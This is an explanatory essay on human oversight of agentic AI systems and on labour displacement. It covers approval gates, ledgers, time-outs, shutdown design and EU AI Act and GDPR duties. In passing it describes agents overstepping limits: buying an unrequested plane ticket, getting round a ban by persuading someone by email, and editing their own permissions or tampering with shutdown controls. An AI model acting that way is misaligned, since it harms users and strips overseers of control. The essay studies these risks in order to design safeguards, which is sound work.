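# Human oversight and labour displacement as ethical problems of agentic AI

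## What agentic AI systems are and why they raise both problems

An agentic AI system is an AI system that can adaptably pursue complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. A person sets a goal, and the system works out the steps, carries them out through other software and changes course when a step fails. This independence raises two ethical problems. The first is human oversight, which covers any arrangement by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system, because people need some way to keep control of what it does. The second is labour displacement, because people who used to do the work may lose it.

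An AI agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads the amount and vendor from each photo, categorises the expense and files it in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap that Claude has no information about, Claude may pause and ask whether to fetch the expenses policy from a shared drive before trying again.

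What an agent can do depends on its model, harness, tools and environment. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are software the agent can use, such as email or an expenses program, and the environment is the product it runs in and the files it can reach. Without tools, Claude could read a receipt but could not file it. Anthropic treats all four layers as sources of capability and as places where people can exercise oversight.

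### Agenticness as a matter of degree

The definition above comes from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper splits "agenticness" into four components and treats it as a matter of degree, without drawing a line between agents and other systems.

Goal complexity is how hard a system's goals would be for a person to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than a classifier that can only sort the same questions into "law" and "programming". Environmental complexity depends on whether the settings in which the system succeeds cross several domains, involve many people, stretch over long periods or require outside tools. A program that plays any board game expertly has greater environmental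 complexity than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. A human customer-service representative is more adaptable than an automated system that follows fixed rules. Independent execution is the extent to which the system can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain circumstances has more independent execution than one that a person must operate continuously.

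None of this requires consciousness, a human-like manner or a body. The agents Shavit and colleagues have in mind pursue goals that people define rather than choosing their own.

Three years later the field still had no standard definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature under five headings (environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence) and noted that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. The confusion also affects users. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent cite, users were unsure what an agent could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over from it. For oversight and jobs,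 though, the exact list of components probably matters less than the ability to work without a person's help, which both lists include under different names.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that developers can choose this separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Their example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep the agent's model and tools the same and vary only the user's role to show the range of autonomy.

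| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and runs the research | Suggests searches and code; summarises reports on request |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, keeps the hypotheses and data analysis, can take over any step | Reads and summarises reports in parallel |
| Consultant | Comments on the plan and findings; can pause the agent | Plans and carries out the research, asking for direction |
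| Approver | Supplies passwords; confirms the report's format | Makes nearly all other decisions |
| Observer | Can read a log and press an emergency off-switch | Produces the whole report alone |

Each step down the table leaves the user with less control and also with less work.

### The parties, and a plane ticket to Japan

Users are not the only people with a say in what an agent does. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three main parties. The model developer trains the model and so broadly sets its capabilities and behaviour. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system around the model: it writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and provides the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a particular goal. One company may hold several roles, and several companies may share one. In the white paper's example of a scheduling assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI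 is the model developer, OpenAI and the maker of the app share the deployer's role, and the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently, for the party that uses an AI system professionally. A firm that buys an agent for its staff could be a deployer under the Act and a user in the white paper's terms.)

The white paper uses a hypothetical accident to show why the division matters. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agentic assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have prevented this by making the model more reliable and better at following its user's goals. The deployer could have blocked the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have refused to give purchasing authority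 to a system commonly known not to be fully reliable. Even the airline could have required a human's consent to the purchase.

Because there are so many possible remedies, each party can point to another's failure, and the blame may fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. Shavit and colleagues therefore want society to agree on baseline practices for each party, so that people can identify who departed from them after an accident. They also want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They leave open how to divide the responsibility. For an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more of it may fall on the doctor if the agent is used in a hospital, or on the maker if it is a consumer app.

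The remedies also differ in when a person acts. The developer would have acted before anyone used the system, and the user before the agent started. Only the deployer's and the airline's remedies would have had a person step in after the agent started and before the purchase was made.

### Where a person can stand

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that these arrangements differ in kind, and compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If a system is buying a ticket and the user does nothing, the ticket stays in the basket under the first arrangement, while under the second the purchase goes through. An influential older scale of automation places the two next to each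 other, at level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto), and so treats the difference between them as one more increment.

One person can oversee the same system in several ways at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs a human's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route, which the human can override. That human is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, so a person can influence it only through settings chosen beforehand, such as the sensitivity threshold.

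People can also review a system's actions afterwards. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, because the reviewer can correct the system's later behaviour but not the decision under review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, describes tutors who read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave feedback on answers the students had already received. Review is delayed in this sense only if it comes after the output takes effect. If an organisation holds back a batch of decisions until someone has read them, the reader can still stop a bad one, however long the reading takes.

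A person's role in overseeing an agent also determines what they can see. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch, step in, or inspect the finished result, with different information in each role. Someone who approves an outline plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In the cheesecake case, a plan to find ingredients, compare prices and order would have looked harmless. A request to confirm a payment to an airline would have revealed the mistake, unless the user had already confirmed dozens of requests that evening and stopped reading them carefully. A log would have shown the ticket, but too late for the refund. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when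 an agent asks only after an irreversible act.

Commercial products mix these positions. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for online tasks, could buy concert tickets but handed control back to the user for login and payment details, as Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). Claude's users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. For tasks with dozens of actions, where users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, Anthropic added a mode in which the user reviews and approves the whole plan at the start. On several of the company's subscription plans, its coding agent by default no longer relies on users to approve individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

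For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee AI agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand (one kept a list of things the agent must never delete), drew up plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed its output. They rarely watched much, and the researchers suspect this is because they split their work into small tasks that the agents finished quickly. They reviewed code strictly when it had to fit into an existing system and more loosely when it was for a prototype. Interviews with 17 heavy users cannot show how common these habits are elsewhere, but they suggest that a person nominally on the loop may in practice be reviewing the agent's work after the fact. In everyday use, the overseer (the person assigned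 to monitor, approve or stop an agent's actions) is often also the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) examines this dual role.

### Losing a task and losing a job

Labour displacement is the loss of work because machines take over people's tasks, whether through layoffs or reduced hiring. Official statistics capture only part of this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Its narrower category of "long-tenured" displaced workers, the subject of *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), covers only those who had held the job for at least three years. Neither definition depends on whether a machine was the cause, and neither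 includes a graduate who isn't hired because an agent now does what new recruits used to do.

A machine can also take over a task without eliminating a job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains that a job usually combines several tasks. Automation may reduce the demand for labour in the tasks that machines take over while new tasks raise it elsewhere. People still hold jobs that are at least half automated, and these make up 20% of US employment according to *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026) by SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals.

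What happens to the remaining tasks depends partly on how closely they are connected. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises research by Garicano, Li and Wu, according to which AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job, whereas tasks that strongly complement one another may stay together in one job. An office assistant might file expense claims among other duties. If the claims have little to do with the rest of the job, an agent can take them over, and the employer may either cut the assistant's hours or find other work to fill them. If filing claims well depends on knowing who travelled and why, the assistant may keep the task.

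### One property behind both problems

The same expense claims show how independent execution leads to both problems. Suppose a month's claims take an employee two hours, and an agent can file them only if the employee watches every step. The company then saves almost no labour. If the agent is reliable enough that the employee spends only ten minutes reading a summary, the company saves most of the labour, but the employee no longer sees most of what happens. This relation holds generally because supervision is human work. An agent that needs less supervision needs less human work, and it gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake.

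*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a similar shift with an economic model, in which a worker whose tasks AI performs as a chain needs only the skill to verify the end of the chain. Many steps also take less time to check than to do. However, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that too much oversight reduces the efficiency people gain by delegating.

The other components of agenticness also matter because they determine how many kinds of work an agent can attempt. But a system that scored highly on those and poorly on independent execution would still need a person working with it throughout, so it would be much less able to replace that person, though it would be a better tool for them.

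Reducing the human work in each task may or may not reduce the number of jobs. Shavit and colleagues give the example of radiology. Software that only classifies images makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, whereas an agentic tool that compiled reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions without supervision could leave time for many more patients. The radiologist sees more patients if any are waiting, but otherwise the hospital may need fewer radiologists.

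Even when agents improve, oversight shrinks only if somebody decides to relax it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of action grow longer. It recommends human decisions at defined points, based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and advises agent developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed. This rule seems sensible for safety, but each well-founded relaxation also removes a little more human work.

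The white paper nevertheless discusses the two problems separately. It covers oversight in seven practices for developers, deployers and users: testing whether an agent suits its task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, setting cautious defaults, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to a person, and keeping it interruptible. It discusses displacement later, among the "indirect impacts" of using many systems together, alongside races to adopt agents, shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders, and failures that strike many systems at once. Shavit and colleagues expect the seven practices to only partly address these impacts, and call for collaboration across the industry and measures by society as a whole.

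The separation is justified because any one of four parties could have stopped the plane ticket purchase, while no single developer, deployer or user can stop displacement, which results from the decisions of many firms. Displacement may be greatest when agents work exactly as intended. Good practice by each party may add to it, since employers can hand the most work to the agents they have most reason to trust.

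## The case for requiring a person's approval

Even an agent that an employer has good reason to trust will sometimes make mistakes, some of which cannot be undone. The usual safeguard is to require a person's approval. Shavit and colleagues recommend this for decisions where even a small chance of error is too much, such as large, irreversible financial transactions. Agent developers have widely adopted it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that can pause to ask for a person's permission.

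Approval can catch errors, keep a person answerable for what the agent does, and show respect for the people it affects. These purposes often support the same rule, but they require different things of the approver and can conflict.

### Catching rare errors

Agents work in long chains of steps, so an error that is rare at each step becomes likely over the whole task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 95% of runs to be free of errors, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

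Most of these errors matter little, because the agent or its user can correct them. A badly worded search wastes a few seconds. If only five of the 100 steps are irreversible, say two payments and three emails, the chance of an error in at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If the agent asks for approval only before those five steps, the user can stop an irreversible error without having to review the other 95 steps. How much this helps depends on how well the user checks. A user who catches four in five wrong proposals cuts the risk from about 5% of runs to about 1%, while a user who catches half cuts it to about 2.5%.

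The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands its goal early on may carry the mistake through everything that follows, so some runs contain many errors and others none. This makes the 37% figure too pessimistic, but it also strengthens the case for asking for approval at irreversible steps, because a request there can expose a mistake made much earlier. The cheesecake assistant, for instance, had presumably gone wrong well before it reached the airline's payment page.

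Thorough testing could in principle replace some of this checking. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that was building an agent to troubleshoot problems with Amazon's cloud service. The company split the agent's work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and tested each separately. But an agent that does each part reliably may still fail to chain the parts together. Real settings also contain rare situations that testers did not anticipate, which has significantly slowed the deployment of self-driving cars. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers and users may have to rely more on approval while testing remains immature.

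This part of the case weakens as agents improve. At 99.9% accuracy per step, about 90% of runs would contain no errors and only about 0.5% would contain an irreversible one. A firm running such an agent a thousand times a day would still expect about five runs a day with an irreversible mistake. Whether preventing them is worth 5,000 approvals a day depends on how much harm the mistakes would do.

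### Keeping someone answerable

A person's approval may be worth requiring even when it does not improve the result. The white paper, crediting Crootof and colleagues, notes that a human in the loop can also help assign liability or preserve human dignity.

Philosophical work on what makes a person answerable for a machine's actions grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone launches them. Critics feared a "responsibility gap", a situation in which no moral agent is responsible (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). Campaigners and many governments called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

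They first argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. The person may also have too little information, press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or misjudge what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful control on a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone in the grip of a phobia fails the first test, because the fear overrides even reasons they accept. A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons behind the action are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the human decision process and derive two necessary conditions for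 meaningful control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would have to behave differently. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by looking for the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking if all the past cases were alike. An agent that has bought the right groceries fifty times may be following its user's wishes, or repeating a pattern that happens to fit them.

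The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot respond properly at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to an earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the condition can fail even when everyone means well. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

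The same could happen with an office agent that asks before every payment. Its maker knows how often it confuses two suppliers but believes that the customer takes responsibility for a payment by approving it. The customer accepts that responsibility but believes the agent does not make such mistakes. The gap would remain even though the agent asked for approval every time.

The account does not require a person to approve each action. In the weapons debate, Asaro and others insisted that a human operator must decide on every individual attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapons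 well enough. (In later work, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, began turning the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that people and software take turns driving.)

Still, approval has a particular advantage with agentic systems, because an agent works out its own steps and the user who sets the goal often cannot foresee them. A user can probably understand one payment, with its amount and recipient on the screen, more easily than they can understand in advance everything an agent might do to get a cheesecake.

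### Respecting the people affected

Some opponents of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the technology. Anyone who accepts this objection should want a person to decide even where the machine would make fewer mistakes. In such cases, the aim of showing respect can conflict with the aim of catching errors.

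How far the principle reaches beyond killing is less clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to protect human control wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake, and they mention transport, healthcare and personal data. That would cover an agent that could end a patient's treatment, but not one that orders flour, and it is hard to see how the miller is wronged if nobody approved the order. Respect therefore seems a strong reason to require a person's approval for a few decisions, but a weak one for most of what agents do.

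Even the stronger cases are open to dispute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can remain responsible for decisions they hand to a machine, and they do not rule out that highly autonomous future weapons could remain under meaningful control. Approval also shows little respect for the person affected if the approver only clicks a button. A patient, for example, gains little from the signature of a doctor who did not consider the patient's case.

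### Approval among the other controls

Shavit and colleagues combine approval with stricter and looser controls. The strictest is a ban. For example, they suggest it may be prudent to prevent agents from controlling weapons at all. The model developer can build such a limit into the model, the deployer can write it into the surrounding software, and the user can add others. A capable agent may find ways around a ban, such as persuading someone by email to take the forbidden action. To reduce this risk, deployers can restrict the agent's outside contacts to monitored channels.

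Approval covers actions that the agent is allowed to take but that are too consequential to leave to it alone. Time-outs guard against an agent running unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. The deployer makes the agent stop periodically until a person has reviewed its work and reauthorised it. Since a time-out depends on the clock, it can halt an agent even if none of its actions would have triggered an approval prompt.

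For everything else, the white paper recommends a ledger, a record of the agent's actions that the user can read afterwards. A ledger lets the user see many more actions without slowing the agent much. Under the white paper's rule, actions that people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. In the cheesecake case, the shops the agent searched and the items it put in the basket could go in the ledger, while the payment would need approval.

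The last resort is to turn the agent off. The white paper recommends that users be able, at any time, to stop the whole agent or just one category of action, for example by revoking access to financial credentials. Stopping an agent midway through a task can cause problems. In the paper's example, an agent arranging a meeting for five people has sent two invitations when the user shuts it down, so two people expect a meeting that may never happen. The paper proposes that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, in this case a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place. The script would also help if the agent crashed.

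Such fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complicated, and winding down a complex task may require another agent. Shutdown also has to reach any sub-agents, which are agents that the first agent starts to do parts of its work. Otherwise the user could stop the scheduler while a sub-agent kept sending invitations. If the user cannot or will not act, the deployer or the data centre operator could stop the agent. Shavit and colleagues allow for exceptions where stopping would do more harm than good, as when a malfunctioning agent is assisting in a life-threatening emergency.

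By July 2026 the Singapore Consensus had expanded interruptibility to mean that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with these controls. The white paper had suggested that developers make graceful shutdown a primary goal of the agent. The Consensus calls for building the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, as a privilege of the system the agent runs on. That seems safer, because a malfunctioning agent may no longer follow the goals its developers gave it.

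The Consensus also calls for intermediate steps, so that people can slow an agent down, pause it or cut it off from other systems before terminating it. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, when necessary, reversing its effects there. The Consensus describes one method from Google Cloud, an "undo stack", which bundles the agent's actions into chunks that people can reverse together.

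Better ways to undo actions reduce the need for approval, because an agent can take a reversible action without asking first and record it in a ledger. But an undo feature cannot make someone forget an email or oblige an airline to give a refund. Approval therefore matters most for actions that have effects outside the system the user or deployer controls.

### Choosing which actions need approval

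Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, offers five tests for when to interrupt an agent.

| Test | Reasons to ask a person | Reasons to let the agent proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | It would delete files, send an email or buy something | It would read a file or search the web |
| Scope | It affects other people or outside systems | Its effects are purely local |
| Cost | It is expensive, such as a very large computation | It is cheap |
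| Confidence | The agent is unsure what the user meant | The request is clear |
| Novelty | The agent has not done this before in this setting | It is routine |

Roitman sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by risk. The agent takes low-risk actions without asking and logs them. For medium-risk actions the user is on the loop, so the agent notifies them and allows a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. For high-risk actions it waits until the user approves, rejects or changes the proposal.

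The plane ticket to Japan would probably have failed the tests of reversibility, scope, cost and novelty. It might have passed the test of confidence, because an agent can misunderstand a request and still be quite sure that it understood. A confidence test is useful for prompting an agent to ask what its user wants before it wastes effort, but it is a poor safeguard on its own. Software outside the agent can check a ticket's price and refund rules.

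Designers disagree about what to do in doubtful cases. *Magentic-UI* (2025) includes instructions for a model that decides whether an agent must ask for approval. Submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase require approval, an ordinary web search does not, and the model should require approval when unsure. Under the instructions in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of how models supervise background agents, the model should instead ask a person only if an action is materially risky, for example because it is destructive, costly or based on conflicting evidence, and not merely because the agent is about to commit to it. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests how people and agents work together, scores each request for authorisation from 0 to 2, with lower scores for requests about trivial matters or things the user has already confirmed. The cautious default makes sense for actions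 that nobody can undo, but applying it to every action would bring back the 95 unnecessary requests.

Fixed rules can settle many cases before anyone has to judge them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computations that uses such rules. At its "approve" setting, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting a computation. The restriction on writing elsewhere protects the approval system itself, because an agent that could freely edit its own configuration might change its permissions. The platform also has an "autopilot" setting, at which agents act without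 confirmation.

Rules that apply to one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many actions. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military agents, addresses this with an "irreversibility budget". Each possible action has a score between 0, for fully reversible, and 1. The agent keeps a running total of its actions' scores and must stop for reauthorisation when the total reaches a budget that a commander sets for the mission. A civilian version might score each email to a customer at 0.05 and set the budget at 1, so that the agent would have to stop after the twentieth email even if no single email seemed worth checking. How well this works depends on the scores, which people would have to agree on beforehand.

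*Agent-Native Applications* describes requests for approval that designers specify in advance, requests that an agent makes when it is uncertain, and requests that coordinating software makes when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs across several agents. The last kind could catch a problem that no single agent could detect.

### Approval in name only

Shavit and colleagues recognise that a person may approve an action without really judging it. They first point out that a user who sees only a request to run a command, or to pay a company with an unfamiliar name, may lack the context to understand what will follow. Showing the agent's written reasoning helps, but models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, and an agent asked to justify an action afterwards is likely to make up an explanation. An approval request that gives the amount, the recipient and the refund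 terms is probably more useful than one that explains why the purchase is a good idea.

The number of requests is also a problem, because a user who gets many must decide each one quickly. Shavit and colleagues worry that approval could become a "rubber stamp" that catches no harmful actions, and ask whether minimum review times would help, but leave the question open. A forced delay gives people time to think, but it cannot make them use it, and it slows down every harmless request.

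A person who approves actions without judging them catches no errors and shows no respect to the people affected. Who is answerable depends on why the approver failed to judge. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, someone who had the information and the time but chose to click through resembles a drunk driver, and responsibility traces back to that choice. But someone who received a cryptic prompt every few seconds could not have understood what they were approving, so responsibility may lie with whoever designed the arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers must not make this check unduly difficult.

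*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats human approval as a claim that firms should support with evidence. If approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy states. Useful evidence includes how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows them the likely consequences. An evaluator can also test whether approvers notice errors by mixing harmless but materially wrong proposals in with the real ones and blocking them before they take effect.

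## What the law requires of human overseers

European Union law already distinguishes between a person who assesses a decision and one who only approves it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people that machines make alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require certain AI systems to include the means for people to oversee them, and the organisations that use those systems to appoint competent overseers.

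Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. Its agent reads each CV, scores it against the job description, invites the 100 highest-scoring applicants to an interview and emails a rejection to the other 1,900. The retailer has assigned one of its recruiters to oversee the agent.

### When an agent is high-risk

The AI Act's main oversight duties, in Articles 14 and 26, cover only "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need an outside safety assessment. Others are high-risk because their intended use falls within one of eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

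The retailer's agent almost certainly qualifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the Act. One of their employment examples is a tool that scores and ranks candidates. The Commission considers it high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because they rely mainly on its rankings. Software that only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Employment Spotlight* that adding a human in the loop does not by itself change a system's classification. The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them.

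Under the draft, a general-purpose agent also counts as high-risk if its seller presents it as suitable for almost anything. Forbidding its use for recruitment in the terms of service makes no difference if the sales material promotes that use. A seller can avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses clearly and consistently. A retailer that still uses the agent to screen job applicants may take on the provider's legal duties.

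Many agents will fall outside these rules because the classification depends on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts. An assistant sold only for shopping would not be high-risk, even though it could buy an expensive plane ticket by mistake, because shopping is not one of the eight areas.

### What the overseer must be able to do

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 lists five things a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

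| The overseer must be able to | For the retailer's recruiter, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the agent scores unusual careers unreliably, and noticing if it suddenly rejects everyone from one college |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong | Knowing that a low score may colour their reading of a good CV |
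| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 62 reflects experience or a resemblance to past recruits |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reading some applications without the agent, or putting a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting the rejections midway, with a record of who has already received one |

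Article 14 requires a person to approve each decision only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 by itself would therefore allow the recruiter to be on the loop while the agent sends the rejections.

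The law requires providers only to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and people who know about a bias can still have it. A provider could clearly warn the recruiter about the bias and still supply a screen that shows the score in large red figures above the CV.

### Who owes what

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which here means the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

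The retailer is the deployer, so under Article 26 it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent seems to lack the necessary authority. The retailer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the agent on them. If the retailer has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

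None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

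One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows the official European standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

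McCann FitzGerald explains that the Act will not cover a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A retailer that installs its agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid Articles 14 and 26 for some time. That period could be short if replacing the underlying model, which agents' makers do often, counts as a significant change.

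### Why a token human is not enough

The GDPR applies to the retailer today. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome.

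European data protection authorities stated in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. An employer therefore cannot avoid it by having someone click "confirm" before the rejections go out. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on applying the rule, likewise treats a decision as "solely" automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention.

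Courts have taken a similar view. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found it had not shown that the reviews were more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency that supplied scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the agent's score could count as the decision if the recruiter almost always follows it.

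In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, examined why human reviews of automated decisions fail. The paper does not interpret the law, but it explains that a process is in effect automated if people accept its output mainly because a machine produced it. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role.

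Poland's public employment service formally met the first condition. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and advisers could override it. But the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The condition about intentions is harder to specify in a job description. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So a recruiter with every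 power in Article 14 might still accept a biased ranking if it seemed to suit the employer.

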